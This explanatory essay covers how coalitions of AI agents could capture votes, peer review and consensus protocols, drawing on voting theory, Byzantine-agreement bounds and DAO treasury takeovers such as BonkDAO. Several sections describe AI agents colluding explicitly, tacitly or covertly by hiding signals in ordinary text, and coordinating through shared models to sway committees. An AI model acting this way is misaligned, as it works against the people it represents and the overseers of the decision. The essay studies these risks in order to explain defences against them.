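# Coalitions of AI agents and the capture of votes, peer review and consensus

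## What does it mean for AI agents to capture a collective decision?

Groups make many decisions by pooling separate judgements. Shareholders vote on directors, referees assess papers, users rate one another's posts, and networks of computers agree on which transactions to record. AI agents now take part in some of these procedures, as voters, as reviewers or as advisers to the people who vote. The procedures work because they combine many judgements that are more or less separate. When some participants act together, a minority can sometimes decide a question that the rules leave to the whole group. AI agents make acting together easier, because one person can run a thousand of them and many people can rent the same one.

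An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as casting a vote or filing a review, with little step-by-step direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and repeats the process. The study calls the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts its principal.

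Suppose nine companies share a piece of software, and each sends one agent to a committee that approves changes to it. A change is approved if at least five agents vote and more than half of the votes cast are in favour. The minimum of five is a quorum, the participation or support that a vote needs to be valid. If three of the agents agree beforehand how they will vote, they are a coalition, a set of participants who coordinate their votes, reviews or messages towards a shared aim. When only five agents vote, these three can pass a change that the other six companies would have rejected.

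A coalition of AI agents captures a collective decision when it secures an outcome that goes against what the other participants would have chosen, or against what the rules are meant to achieve. Even a majority can do this. If a committee exists to keep faulty code out, and a five-agent majority approves faulty code because the agents' owners trade favours, the decision defeats the committee's purpose even though the votes were counted correctly.

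A bloc is a set of votes cast the same way. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since the cause may be agreement, common ownership or similarity between the voters. Sybil identities are accounts that look independent but are run by one party. If five of the nine companies on the committee are shells with the same owner, the committee really has five members, and one of them holds a majority of the votes.

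### Four kinds of decision

Counted votes are the simplest kind of collective decision. A tally can settle competing interests or pool knowledge. Settling interests requires only that each vote belong to whoever the rules gave it to, while pooling knowledge requires the voters' errors to be independent. Suppose each of the nine agents has a one-in-five chance of passing a faulty change. If all nine vote and err independently, a majority errs about 2% of the time. If they are nine copies that always err together, the figure is 20%, the same as for a single agent.

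AI is already entering shareholder voting. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan Chase's asset-management unit will use an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, to manage its votes at US companies. The platform will analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers, as outside advisory firms used to do. People will still be involved, but the advice on thousands of ballots will come from a single AI system.

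Peer review relies on far fewer judges. An editor or programme committee reads a handful of reports and assumes that each reviewer read the paper alone and has no stake in the outcome. With so few reports, one reviewer who is not independent matters a good deal. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AAAI conference, a large AI research meeting, gave one AI-generated review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 edition. Each AI review was clearly labelled and appeared alongside at least two human ones. The same paper notes that some human reviewers had begun to use AI against explicit guidance. These reviews carry no label, so an editor with three reports may have fewer than three independent readings.

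Platforms that let anyone with an account flag or rate a post, a product or a seller treat the number of marks as evidence. This assumes that different accounts represent different people with different experiences. The assumption fails badly on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Reid and colleagues report that the platform had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person. An upvote count on such a platform can mislead even if nobody conspires.

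Consensus protocols let separate machines agree on a single record or action even when some of them fail or cheat, provided that no more than a fixed share go wrong at the same time. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes systems in which a quorum of agents, verifiers or voters must approve an action before it takes effect. This prevents one broken agent from doing damage alone, but it introduces the danger of what the paper calls "capturing the quorum", in which enough approvers go wrong together that a harmful action passes with all the required approvals.

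### Three routes to influence

The obvious way for a coalition of AI agents to capture a decision is to hold enough votes. It can recruit allies, buy voting rights or create Sybil identities, and then it doesn't need to convince anyone else. Rules could limit this. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) sets out a condition that caps the voting power of AI agents at a chosen fraction of the total in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members control its funds and rules through votes recorded on a blockchain. According to the paper, no current DAO enforces such a cap.

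A coalition short of votes can try to persuade other agents. If the nine agents discuss a change before they vote, two of them may persuade three others, and the tally will then show five sincere votes. Experiments suggest that language models are easy to persuade. In one that Reid and colleagues cite, a single persuasive adversary in a debate among models cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Persuasion leaves the least trace in the record, since each owner's agent casts its own vote and "means" it.

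The remaining way to capture a decision is to influence who takes part, including who sits on the committee, who reviews which paper and who turns up. The three coordinated agents in the example needed low attendance, and a coalition that can choose the time of the vote can arrange that. Staying away can also work better than voting no. Suppose two of the nine agents are offline. Three opponents who attend will lose by four votes to three. If they stay away instead, only four agents remain, which is too few for a quorum, and the change fails.

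### Where a bloc comes from

Five agents that cast identical votes may all belong to one owner. The owner may disclose this, as a fund discloses its shares, or conceal it with Sybil identities. Either way, the agents carry out that one owner's will.

Agents with different owners may also coordinate with each other. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which each watches what the others do and adapts. Reid and colleagues add a covert form, in which agents hide signals inside ordinary text or actions. All of this can happen without any owner asking for it. An agent told to get its company's changes approved may find, over many rounds, that approving another agent's changes helps get its own approved.

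Agents may also vote the same way because they are alike. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Shared training is one such cause. The voting service Event Horizon, which built AI delegates for DAOs, is an unusually pure case. According to its *Technical specifications*, its agents all shared the same model weights and the same store of documents, and differed only in the personality and memory that each user had supplied. Event Horizon explains that the agents voted on a copy of each proposal and the winning side took the whole pool's vote in the real one, which removed any variety that was left.

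By the definitions above, agents that are merely alike are not a coalition, and when they pass a faulty change together, nobody has captured the decision. The change is still adopted, because the approval rule counts votes without considering how they came about. Five votes from agents with one owner, five from a cartel and five from agents that are merely alike have the same effect. An outsider can also exploit the similarity, since an argument or deception that works on one copy will probably work on the others, and swaying one may sway the rest without further effort.

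An agent that knows it is facing near-copies of itself may reason that they will choose whatever it chooses, and so pick the option that suits them all. Hammond and colleagues discuss this reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, as a possible way for AI agents to avoid conflict. Committee members who reasoned this way would coordinate without exchanging messages, meeting or even having observed one another before. It is unclear whether this counts as tacit collusion or only similarity. Hammond and colleagues also remark that the line between explicit and tacit collusion may break down for AI agents, which is especially relevant here.

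How a coalition formed matters a great deal when someone has to answer for its votes. If one owner secretly controls five seats, that owner has deceived the committee, and the natural remedy is to tie each seat to a verified principal. That remedy does nothing about five separate companies whose agents have learned to trade approvals. In that case, the committee would have to examine the agents' messages and voting patterns and decide whom to penalise. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, call this the attribution problem: investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but can hardly tell which part of a model's training produced a collusive habit. They add that a developer can copy or slightly alter a punished agent and redeploy it under a new name.

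When agents vote alike because they run the same model, there may be no one to punish. Each company made a sensible choice of model, and the problem comes from the choices combined. Penalties cannot deter an agreement that was never made. Variety might help, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* recommends rules that require different operators, jurisdictions and implementations. A committee that misjudges why a bloc formed will therefore tend to choose the wrong remedy. For example, nine verified owners using the same model would pass any identity check.

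### Collusion and ordinary cooperation

Now suppose five of the companies belong to a trade association, publish a joint position on a proposed change and campaign for it. Their agents vote together and win. Few people would object, even though a cartel's agents would cast the same votes.

A taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues helps explain why. It sorts failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and the behaviour the system's designers intended. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict is when agents with different goals do. In collusion, agents cooperate where they were supposed to compete, such as in a market. The taxonomy also includes seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and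 multi-agent security. Similar models that fail together are listed under network effects rather than collusion, which fits the idea that nobody colluded.

The paper acknowledges that collusion has no universal definition, but says the term generally means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. Classic cases also break a law, rule or ethical standard. The trade association disadvantages the companies that lose the vote, as any winning side does, but it isn't colluding, because it acts openly and within the rules, and its opponents can answer its arguments or organise in turn. The same is true of a political party.

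Delegation, in which voters hand their votes to a representative, concentrates power in fewer hands, but openly and with the voters' consent. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) describes it as one response to a familiar problem: studying a proposal takes effort, and a single voter is unlikely to change the result. On the Cardano blockchain, for example, currency holders can pass their voting power to delegated representatives.

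Their mathematical model also shows that agreement by itself proves little. One rule in the model pays representatives only when they belong to a sufficiently large winning coalition. When all the representatives put the same positive effort into informing themselves, voting honestly is strictly the best choice for each, provided that the others do too. But the same rule may also have equilibria in which they vote insincerely, so an observer who saw only the large majorities could not tell whether the votes were honest.

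Hammond and colleagues use a wider definition for AI agents, under which collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It requires neither secrecy nor intent, which is hard to ascribe to a simple trading program. Idowu and colleagues start from the older idea of a coordinated departure from prescribed rules or norms for gain at others' expense. The two definitions can give different answers in the example. If the committee never forbade prior arrangements, the three agents that fixed their votes may have broken no rule, though six companies would call the arrangement unwanted. The wider definition requires someone to decide who is entitled to judge cooperation unwanted. The narrower one is hard to apply to agents because most committees wrote their rules only with people in mind. Idowu and colleagues also warn against being too strict, because agents under heavy penalties for coordination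 may also give up useful cooperation. A group that admits agents would do well to state beforehand which arrangements members may make and which they must disclose.

### People, simulations and deployed agents

The evidence comes from three sources of very unequal size. In the best-documented captures, people took over decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) or formed rings of reviewers who favoured one another's papers. These cases show which rules can be exploited, but not how often AI agents would exploit them.

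Most of what researchers know about the agents themselves, including the debate result above, comes from simulations and laboratory experiments. In a milder test, *DAO-AI* (2025) built an AI voter, ran it on more than 3,000 past proposals and found that its choices aligned strongly with the actual outcomes. No money moved and no one tried to mislead the voter. Close alignment with past majorities also may not be desirable in a voter meant to add a separate judgement. Hammond and colleagues reviewed the research on AI collusion in early 2025 and found nearly all of it either speculative or confined to simple settings.

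Deployed systems provide the least evidence. The standard example involves prices rather than votes. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose where stations had competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 version of the study and report a 28% rise in markets with two stations, while Reid and colleagues cite the version published in 2024 and report a rise of roughly 36% in markets with two or three. Those algorithms were much simpler than a language model. Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that nobody had yet observed, at scale, agents capturing the shared infrastructure they operate on.

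AI agents that vote are still rare. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains. Of the 750 with a usable description, ten described agents as participants in governance. Event Horizon, one of the most ambitious projects of this kind, ran more than 200 agents at its peak, but its main grant of voting power lapsed around September 2025, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*.

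## How large must a coalition be to decide the outcome?

In the earlier example, three coordinated agents could decide the vote of a nine-member committee because only five agents voted. In a larger group, or at full attendance, the number needed depends mostly on how everyone else votes. A hundred colluders in an electorate of 10,000 can come close to controlling the outcome or have no effect on it. The evidence is mathematical, apart from some computer simulations and one small experiment on language models.

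### Against voters who split evenly

In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, calculated how much influence a bloc has when it votes together and everyone else is undecided. Suppose a bloc of k voters all vote yes, while n other voters each choose yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin. The gap between the others' yes and no votes averages zero, with a standard deviation of √n. The bloc loses only if the others favour no by more than k votes, so it wins with a probability of about Φ(k/√n). Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

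With 10,000 other voters, the standard deviation of their margin is 100 votes. A bloc of 100, about 1% of all the votes, wins with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and a bloc of 200 wins about 98% of the time. Some of these wins are luck, since a bloc with no influence would still be on the winning side half the time. The bloc of 100 decides the outcome only when the others' margin is below 100, which happens in about 68% of cases.

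Large electorates are more exposed than small ones because the number of votes a bloc needs grows only with the square root of n, the number of other voters. For the same 84% chance of winning, a bloc needs 10 votes against 100 others, but only 1,000 against a million, or 0.1%. Low turnout, which is common in DAOs, reduces n and therefore the number of votes needed.

The same arithmetic gives voters a reason to form blocs. In an electorate of 10,000 coin-tossers, one voter's ballot decides the result about 0.8% of the time. If 141 of them agree to vote among themselves first and then all back the winning side, each member's vote within the bloc decides the final result almost 6% of the time. Members gain this influence at the expense of everyone outside the bloc, who can respond only by forming blocs of their own.

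### Against voters who know something

Members of a group that exists to pool knowledge are better modeled as voters who are right more often than not than as coin-tossers. If 100 honest voters each independently pick the right answer 60% of the time, their majority is wrong about 2% of the time. Adding 10 colluders who always vote for the wrong answer raises this to 13%, adding 20 raises it to 46%, and adding 30 raises it to 82%.

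Of 100 honest voters, 60 are right and 40 are wrong on average, so it takes about 20 colluders to cancel the right answer's lead. That lead grows in proportion to n, while the random variation still grows with √n. With 10,000 honest voters, the right answer leads by 2,000 votes on average, give or take about 100, so the 100 colluders who beat the coin-tossers 84% of the time would have practically no chance.

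The table gives the approximate number of colluding votes that wins about 84% of the time, for honest voters of different accuracy.

| Honest voters | Right 50% of the time | Right 51% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 201,000 |

Even a slight lean towards the right answer protects a very large electorate well, but it protects a small one much less because chance can easily erase the lead. Colluders have an even chance of deciding the outcome when they number about (2p − 1)n, where n is the number of honest voters and p is their accuracy. That is a sixth of all voters when accuracy is 60%, and about 44% when it is 90%.

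In the committee of nine, all members vote and, as before, each honest agent has a one-in-five chance of passing a faulty change. With no colluders, the faulty change passes 2% of the time. One agent that always approves it raises this to 6%, two to 15%, three to 34% and four to 67%. The three colluders therefore no longer control the committee when everyone attends, but they make it 17 times as likely to pass a faulty change. Someone looking only for a coalition with a majority of the seats would miss them.

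### When the honest votes are not separate

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem describes the protection that informed voters provide. Suppose voters err independently and each has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If it is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. Later versions relax some of these conditions. *Hawthorne Jury Theorems* requires only that voters be slightly more accurate than chance on average, but it still requires them to vote on their own best judgement and not with a bloc or faction.

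A coalition plainly breaks that condition. So do voters who never coordinate but tend to make the same mistakes, and a standard formula shows how much this costs. Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' errors: 0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n. With correlation the variance falls less, and n votes carry only as much information as

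n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, which sounds mild, 100 votes count as about nine. Recruiting more voters barely helps, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ. Ten thousand votes with the same correlation still count as slightly fewer than ten.

Nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a wrong majority about 27% of the time, compared with 2% for a hundred independent voters. The correlated hundred would do roughly as badly as the nine, although the exact figure depends on the pattern of correlation among their errors. Ten colluders could then expect a wrong result more than a third of the time, mostly because of mistakes that the honest voters would have made anyway. Whether a correlation of 0.1 is realistic for AI models is an empirical question that belongs with the experiments on panels of models.

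### Three options and false ballots

So far each colluder has voted for the result it wanted. When there are more than two options, a voter may do better by misreporting its preferences, which is known as strategic manipulation. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is possible under almost any rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and no one voter always gets their way, there is some set of ballots at which a voter gains by submitting a false ranking.

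*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single voter can change the outcome. Three voters choose among a, b and c. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and ties go to whichever option comes first in the alphabet. One voter ranks a first, another ranks b first, and the third prefers c, then b, then a. If the third voter votes honestly, all three options tie and a wins, which is that voter's worst result. If the third voter puts b first instead, b wins by two votes to one.

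A coalition can also change the outcome in a larger group. Suppose agents for nine companies vote on suppliers A, B and C, and the supplier with the most votes wins. Four agents rank A first, three rank B first, and two rank C first, B second and A last. If all nine vote for their first choice, A wins with four votes. If the two who favor C vote for B instead, B wins five to four. Those two agents have coordinated and cast false ballots, but it would be odd to call this capture, because five of the nine companies prefer B to A. Evidence that agents vote strategically is therefore weak evidence of capture until someone checks who lost as a result.

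The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options. A vote for the option you like less can only help that option, so an honest vote is always at least as good as a false one. But a coalition that wants a faulty change approved can win without lying if it has enough members or if enough of the other voters don't vote.

The guarantee of honest voting covers only a single decision taken in isolation. Two agents can trade approvals, each voting against its own preference on one change to win on another. A quorum also weakens the guarantee, because an agent that opposes a change can sometimes do better by not voting than by voting against it.

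### How many manipulators are enough

Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that opportunities for manipulation exist, but their theorem would hold even if such an opportunity arose in only one election in a billion. In *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) studied how often a coalition of a given size can change the outcome under scoring rules, which award a fixed number of points for each place in a ballot's ranking. In plurality voting, only first place earns a point. In the Borda count with three candidates, first place earns two points and second place earns one.

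Their first result assumes that the N other voters vote independently and with some real uncertainty. If the coalition grows more slowly than √N, its chance of affecting the outcome shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. This is because, as in Penrose's calculation, the gap between two candidates' scores varies by an amount of order √N. Each manipulator can move that gap by only a few points, so a small coalition matters only when the race is unusually close.

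Suppose a coalition grows faster than √N but more slowly than N, the number of voters. If two or more candidates share the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always make whichever of them it prefers win. If one candidate is the clear favourite, it can almost never change the result. This extends the earlier contrast between coin-tossers and informed voters to elections with many candidates and ballots that may be false. A coalition of order √N can decide a close race, but overturning a clear preference takes one proportional to N.

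Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extended the square-root result to almost every voting rule in common use. The rules they cover turn each ballot into a list of scores, add up the lists, and choose the winner using only the order of the totals. They also worked out how fast the probabilities change as the number of voters, n, grows. If the coalition grows as n to the power 0.4, for example, its chance of finding an opportunity shrinks at least as fast as n to the power −0.1, so a tenfold increase in the electorate cuts the bound by only about a fifth. If the coalition grows faster than the square root of n, its chance of failure falls much more quickly.

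Neither paper settled what happens when the coalition is close to √n. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that for a coalition of c√n voters, the chance of being able to change the result rises smoothly from zero towards one as c increases. A coalition slightly below the threshold can therefore still have a chance of changing the result. The proof assumes that every candidate has at least some fixed chance of winning, however large the electorate, which excludes clear favourites. Mossel and colleagues note that making a hopeless candidate win would take a coalition proportional to n.

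*An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) simulated elections under a rule that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. In an election with n voters, a coalition of about √n could make a randomly chosen candidate win roughly half the time. The chance of success rose with the size of the coalition, but no more steeply in larger electorates.

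*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) gives the most precise result. Under many common rules, the probability that a coalition of B voters can change the outcome of an election with n voters is proportional to B/√n, until that ratio reaches one. Each extra manipulator therefore adds about the same amount to the probability. Some aims are much harder to achieve, such as making the last-placed candidate win. For most scoring rules with m candidates, the probability that a coalition can do this is proportional to B/√n raised to the power m − 1. With ten manipulators, 10,000 voters and three candidates, that is about 1%, compared with 10% for changing the outcome in any way, ignoring constant factors.

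All these results rest on assumptions about how people vote, and the usual one, that every ranking is equally likely, has many critics. Xia lets an imaginary adversary choose the least favourable voting pattern from a wide range, and the square-root result still holds. But when the adversary can also alter a small fixed fraction of the ballots, the coalition's chance of deciding the outcome no longer shrinks as the electorate grows. This suggests that a group's size gives it little protection if it cannot prevent tampering with, say, 1% of its ballots.

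### Hard in theory

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed computational difficulty as a different kind of protection against manipulation. A false ballot helps only if the voter can work out which one to submit, and for some voting rules this is hard to compute. Bartholdi and James Orlin later showed that finding a successful manipulation under the single transferable vote is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every case efficiently.

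NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard because of rare, contrived instances even when the typical one is easy. Procaccia and Rosenschein's results give a quick way to tell whether a coalition can decide a large election. The method compares the number of manipulators with √N, then checks whether there is a clear favourite, and it is almost always right. Mossel and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the smoothness of their curve, because the hardest instances of a computational problem often cluster where the answer flips abruptly from no to yes, and their curve has no such point. In Walsh's simulations, too, finding a manipulation, or proving that none existed, took less computation as the coalition grew.

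In a small group, this kind of computational hardness offers no protection. Five options allow only 120 rankings, so a single voter's program can try them all. Three colluders have about 1.7 million joint ballots to choose from, which a program can still search easily.

Making manipulation hard also leaves cruder methods open. *Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies an outsider who wants a chosen set of parties to win a larger share of a parliament. Working out which parties to add or remove is hard in every variant where it can help. But it is easy to work out which voters to add, as an attacker does with Sybil identities, which voters to remove, and whose votes to buy when each voter has a fixed price.

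Language models could still matter here by finding profitable false ballots for users who would never write a search program. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues could test this. It has 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under five voting rules. In exactly half of them, one voter can gain from a false ballot. The model receives everyone else's ballots and its own true preferences. A program that has tried every possible ballot grades the model's choice. Depending on the prompt, the model is told to vote honestly, get the best result it can, remember that honesty matters, or act as an expert on voting.

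The benchmark's paper reports baselines but no results for language models. A ballot chosen at random succeeds in 22% of the elections where success is possible, so a model would have to score well above that to show that it votes strategically. Random ballots are also false in 93% of the elections where lying cannot help. A strategic voter would vote honestly in those elections, so this second measure would help distinguish it from an erratic one.

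### Agreement when some participants lie

Everything so far assumes a trustworthy count. But machines that keep a shared record often have no central vote counter and must agree by exchanging messages. Some of them may be Byzantine, meaning that they may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously. Unlike an ordinary voter, a Byzantine machine can send a yes vote to one machine and a no vote to another.

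Suppose that A, B and C must settle on yes or no, and that one of them may be lying. C tells A that it votes yes. B then tells A that C voted no. Either B is misreporting what C said, or C told them different things, and A has no way of knowing which. More messages do not help, because the liar can keep up either story. A fourth participant would give A another report to compare. (Signatures that C could not later disown would help too, since A and B could then catch C contradicting itself. The bound that follows assumes there are none.)

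*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates a general result from around 1980. When every participant can message every other and messages arrive reliably and on time, a procedure that guarantees agreement among N participants, B of them Byzantine, exists if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1. The paper explains the bound as ensuring that the honest participants form a strict majority, but a strict majority would need only N ≥ 2B + 1. The additional B participants are needed because Byzantine participants can tell different things to different people. A committee of nine can therefore tolerate two Byzantine members, but it would need a tenth member to withstand a coalition of three.

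Staying inside the bound ensures only that the honest participants finish with the same value, which may still be a bad decision. If all the honest agents run the same flawed model and start from the same mistake, they will all agree on that mistake even when the protocol works perfectly. The bound also counts participants, not owners, so a party that runs a third of the machines under different names has already exceeded it.

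Language models can also fail to agree even when they have a procedure for doing so. Anand and Pappas asked 15 honest agents, all built on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while Byzantine agents tried to prevent agreement. With 15 honest agents, the bound allows up to seven Byzantine ones. In one set of trials, with ten per condition, the honest agents agreed seven times with no Byzantine agents, once with two and three times with four. Because they often failed even without Byzantine agents, much of the problem lay with the honest agents themselves.

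A simple filter fixed this. Before each honest agent chose its next number, ordinary code discarded the highest and lowest proposals, as many from each end as there were Byzantine agents. The honest agents then agreed in all ten trials with two Byzantine agents, and again with four. The filter worked even beyond the theoretical limit, but only because these adversaries always proposed extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas point out that a subtler adversary could get past it by proposing values within the honest range. The model was tiny by current standards, and agents running on a stronger one might agree far more often without the filter.

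### An informed minority

Members of a coalition usually know who their allies are, while everyone else has to guess. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) mathematically analyses the party game of the same name, which isolates this advantage. M of the R players secretly belong to the mafia and know one another. Each day all the players vote to eliminate someone, and each night the mafia eliminates a citizen it chooses. The citizens win if they eliminate the whole mafia in time.

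Without information, the citizens can do no better than eliminate a player at random each day, using a lottery that the mafia cannot rig. The mafia then has a reasonable chance of winning once its size is of order √R, where R is the number of players. In simulations, the two sides had even chances when the mafia had about 0.64√R members, or 64 among 10,000 players. The mafia starts with far too few votes to control a decision, but it wins by eliminating citizens every night until it holds a majority, which is an extreme case of influencing who takes part.

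Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, objected that the earlier theorem does not support the square-root conclusion. The objection looks mistaken, because his counterexample uses limits that change with R, the number of players, which the theorem does not allow. His own derivation reaches the same square root by a different method, and he extends the result to games with a different balance of days and nights. If the group votes in two rounds out of every three instead of one in two, the hidden minority has less time to act, and the critical size rises from the order of √R to the order of R to the power 2/3. For 10,000 players, that is a rise from around 100 to around 460, ignoring constants.

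Information helps the citizens far more. Braverman and colleagues added a single detective, who can secretly check one player's identity each round. The mafia then needs a fixed share of all the players, not just a multiple of √R, to have a comparable chance. The detective has too little time to find all the mafia, so the strategy that works is to compile a list of confirmed citizens, send it privately to the people on it, and then ask the group to eliminate the detective. Elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves that the list is genuine. The citizens on the list can then coordinate their votes by secret ballot, much as the mafia coordinates its moves at night.

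## What do takeovers of decentralized organizations show?

The calculations so far assumed one vote per participant. In most DAOs, however, each governance token carries one vote, and anyone can buy tokens on an exchange, so an attacker who is short of votes can buy more. People have done this repeatedly. These takeovers are unusually well documented because public blockchains record both the votes and the transfers of money out. As far as anyone knows, people carried out all the takeovers described below. The evidence on AI voters comes mostly from one study that replayed old votes.

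### From proposal to execution

*Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical procedure, the one that Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, used in late 2022. To submit a proposal, an account generally needed 25,000 votes, including any delegated by other holders. Users then had about two days to discuss the proposal before the software recorded how many votes each account controlled, and voting stayed open for about three days. The proposal passed if more votes favoured it than opposed it and at least 400,000 votes, or 4% of all Compound's tokens, were in favour. Only yes votes counted towards this quorum, so opponents, unlike members of the nine-agent committee, could vote no without helping the proposal to reach it.

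A DAO proposal usually contains code as well as text. Executing the proposal runs the code, which might change an interest rate, pay a contractor, empty the treasury or replace the voting rules. On Compound, the code of a successful proposal must first wait at least two days in a timelock, a contract that blocks execution until a set time has passed. The delay gives users time to withdraw their money and the proposer time to cancel. Of Compound's first 133 proposals, 101 took effect, 15 lost and 17 were canceled, four of them during the timelock. But a timelock cannot overturn a vote, so someone has to notice the problem and have the power to act on it.

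Other DAOs count votes on an outside website and leave execution to a few trusted key holders. At Convex Finance, for example, the key holders can refuse to execute a proposal they consider harmful, even after it has passed.

### Who turns up

In a typical vote, holders vote only a small share of a DAO's tokens. In *SoK* (2024), Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues looked at the last five votes in each of 26 DAOs and found that holders voted about 5% of all tokens on average. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) reports a similar figure for four large DAOs: Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap. By comparison, shareholders vote about 70% of shares at US companies, according to *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022).

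Turnout looks higher when researchers count only the tokens that are eligible to vote. Messias and colleagues put Compound's average turnout at 33% of eligible tokens, but holders had made only about 27% of all tokens eligible, by delegating the votes to someone else or to themselves. Turnout was therefore roughly 9% of all tokens.

Apathy is only part of the explanation. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs, of which 36 require holders to register before they vote. On average, holders had registered only 21% of the tokens that should have been eligible. Many of the rest were on exchanges or in lending contracts, where their owners usually cannot vote with them. Voting can also cost money. The average transaction fee on Compound was $7.88, which is a lot for a vote that will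 almost certainly not change the result.

The votes that are cast come mostly from very few accounts. Messias and colleagues found that half the votes on a Compound proposal came from an average of 2.84 voters, and never from more than five. For half of the executed proposals, two voters were enough to reach the quorum and win. *Blockchain Governance* likewise found that the top three or four voters usually formed a majority in the DAOs it covered. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) estimates that large "blockvoters" control 76.2% of the voting power in DAO decisions. These voters can dominate a DAO, but they can also protect it if they turn up to vote, because an outsider then has to outvote them.

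### BonkDAO

BonkDAO manages a treasury of BONK, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, on the Solana blockchain. On 30 June 2026 someone using an anonymous wallet submitted a proposal called "Sowellian BonkDAO", which promised reform and rewards for voting yes. It also included an instruction to send 4.43 trillion BONK, worth about $20 million, to a wallet the proposer controlled. The security firm Halborn describes this clause as hidden. Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymous but detailed account, points out that the transfer appeared in the proposal's public list of actions, where anyone could have read it.

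The proposal needed yes votes from about 1% of the BONK supply, or 880 billion tokens, to pass. According to Rekt, a second wallet gathered slightly more than that on 4 and 5 July by buying tokens on exchanges and borrowing others. Halborn puts the cost of the purchases at about $4.4 million. The wallet voted yes on 6 July, the last of six days of voting. The final count was 882.4 billion votes to 0.7 billion, and the attacker cast about 99.9% of all votes. BonkDAO had about 18,000 members, but only six wallets outside the attacker's control took part.

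BonkDAO had set its execution delay to zero, so the money left the treasury as soon as voting closed. About eight hours later, the organisation announced that a malicious proposal had drained its treasury. It also said it had notified the police, according to The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal*. By then the attacker had begun selling the tokens used to win the vote. The attacker could therefore expect to recover much of the $4.4 million spent on them, and the main risk was that BONK would lose value before the sale.

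The attacker passed the quorum by less than 0.3%, and holders of another 1% of the supply could have defeated the proposal by voting no. If holders of 5% of all tokens had voted no, about the average turnout elsewhere, the attacker would have needed about $22 million of BONK, at the same price, to win a $20 million treasury. Buying that much would also have pushed the price up, although the attacker could have resold the tokens afterwards.

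Feichtinger and colleagues had expected DAOs whose treasuries consist mainly of their own token to be less attractive targets, because an attack should make the token's price collapse. Here the stolen funds were all in BONK, and Rekt reports that its price fell by more than 10% over the next day, so the funds kept most of their value on paper. It is unclear whether anyone could sell $19 million of BONK at that price.

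### Smaller and half-abandoned targets

In June 2026 an attacker acquired more than half of the 16,384 tokens of a small project called Token of Power. BeInCrypto's *$1.58 Million Vanishes in Minutes* (2026) reports that the attacker then created a proposal, voted for it and executed it in a single transaction. The proposal issued 10 billion new tokens, which the attacker exchanged for about $1.58 million from a trading pool. The other holders had no time to object, and they had too few votes to block the proposal.

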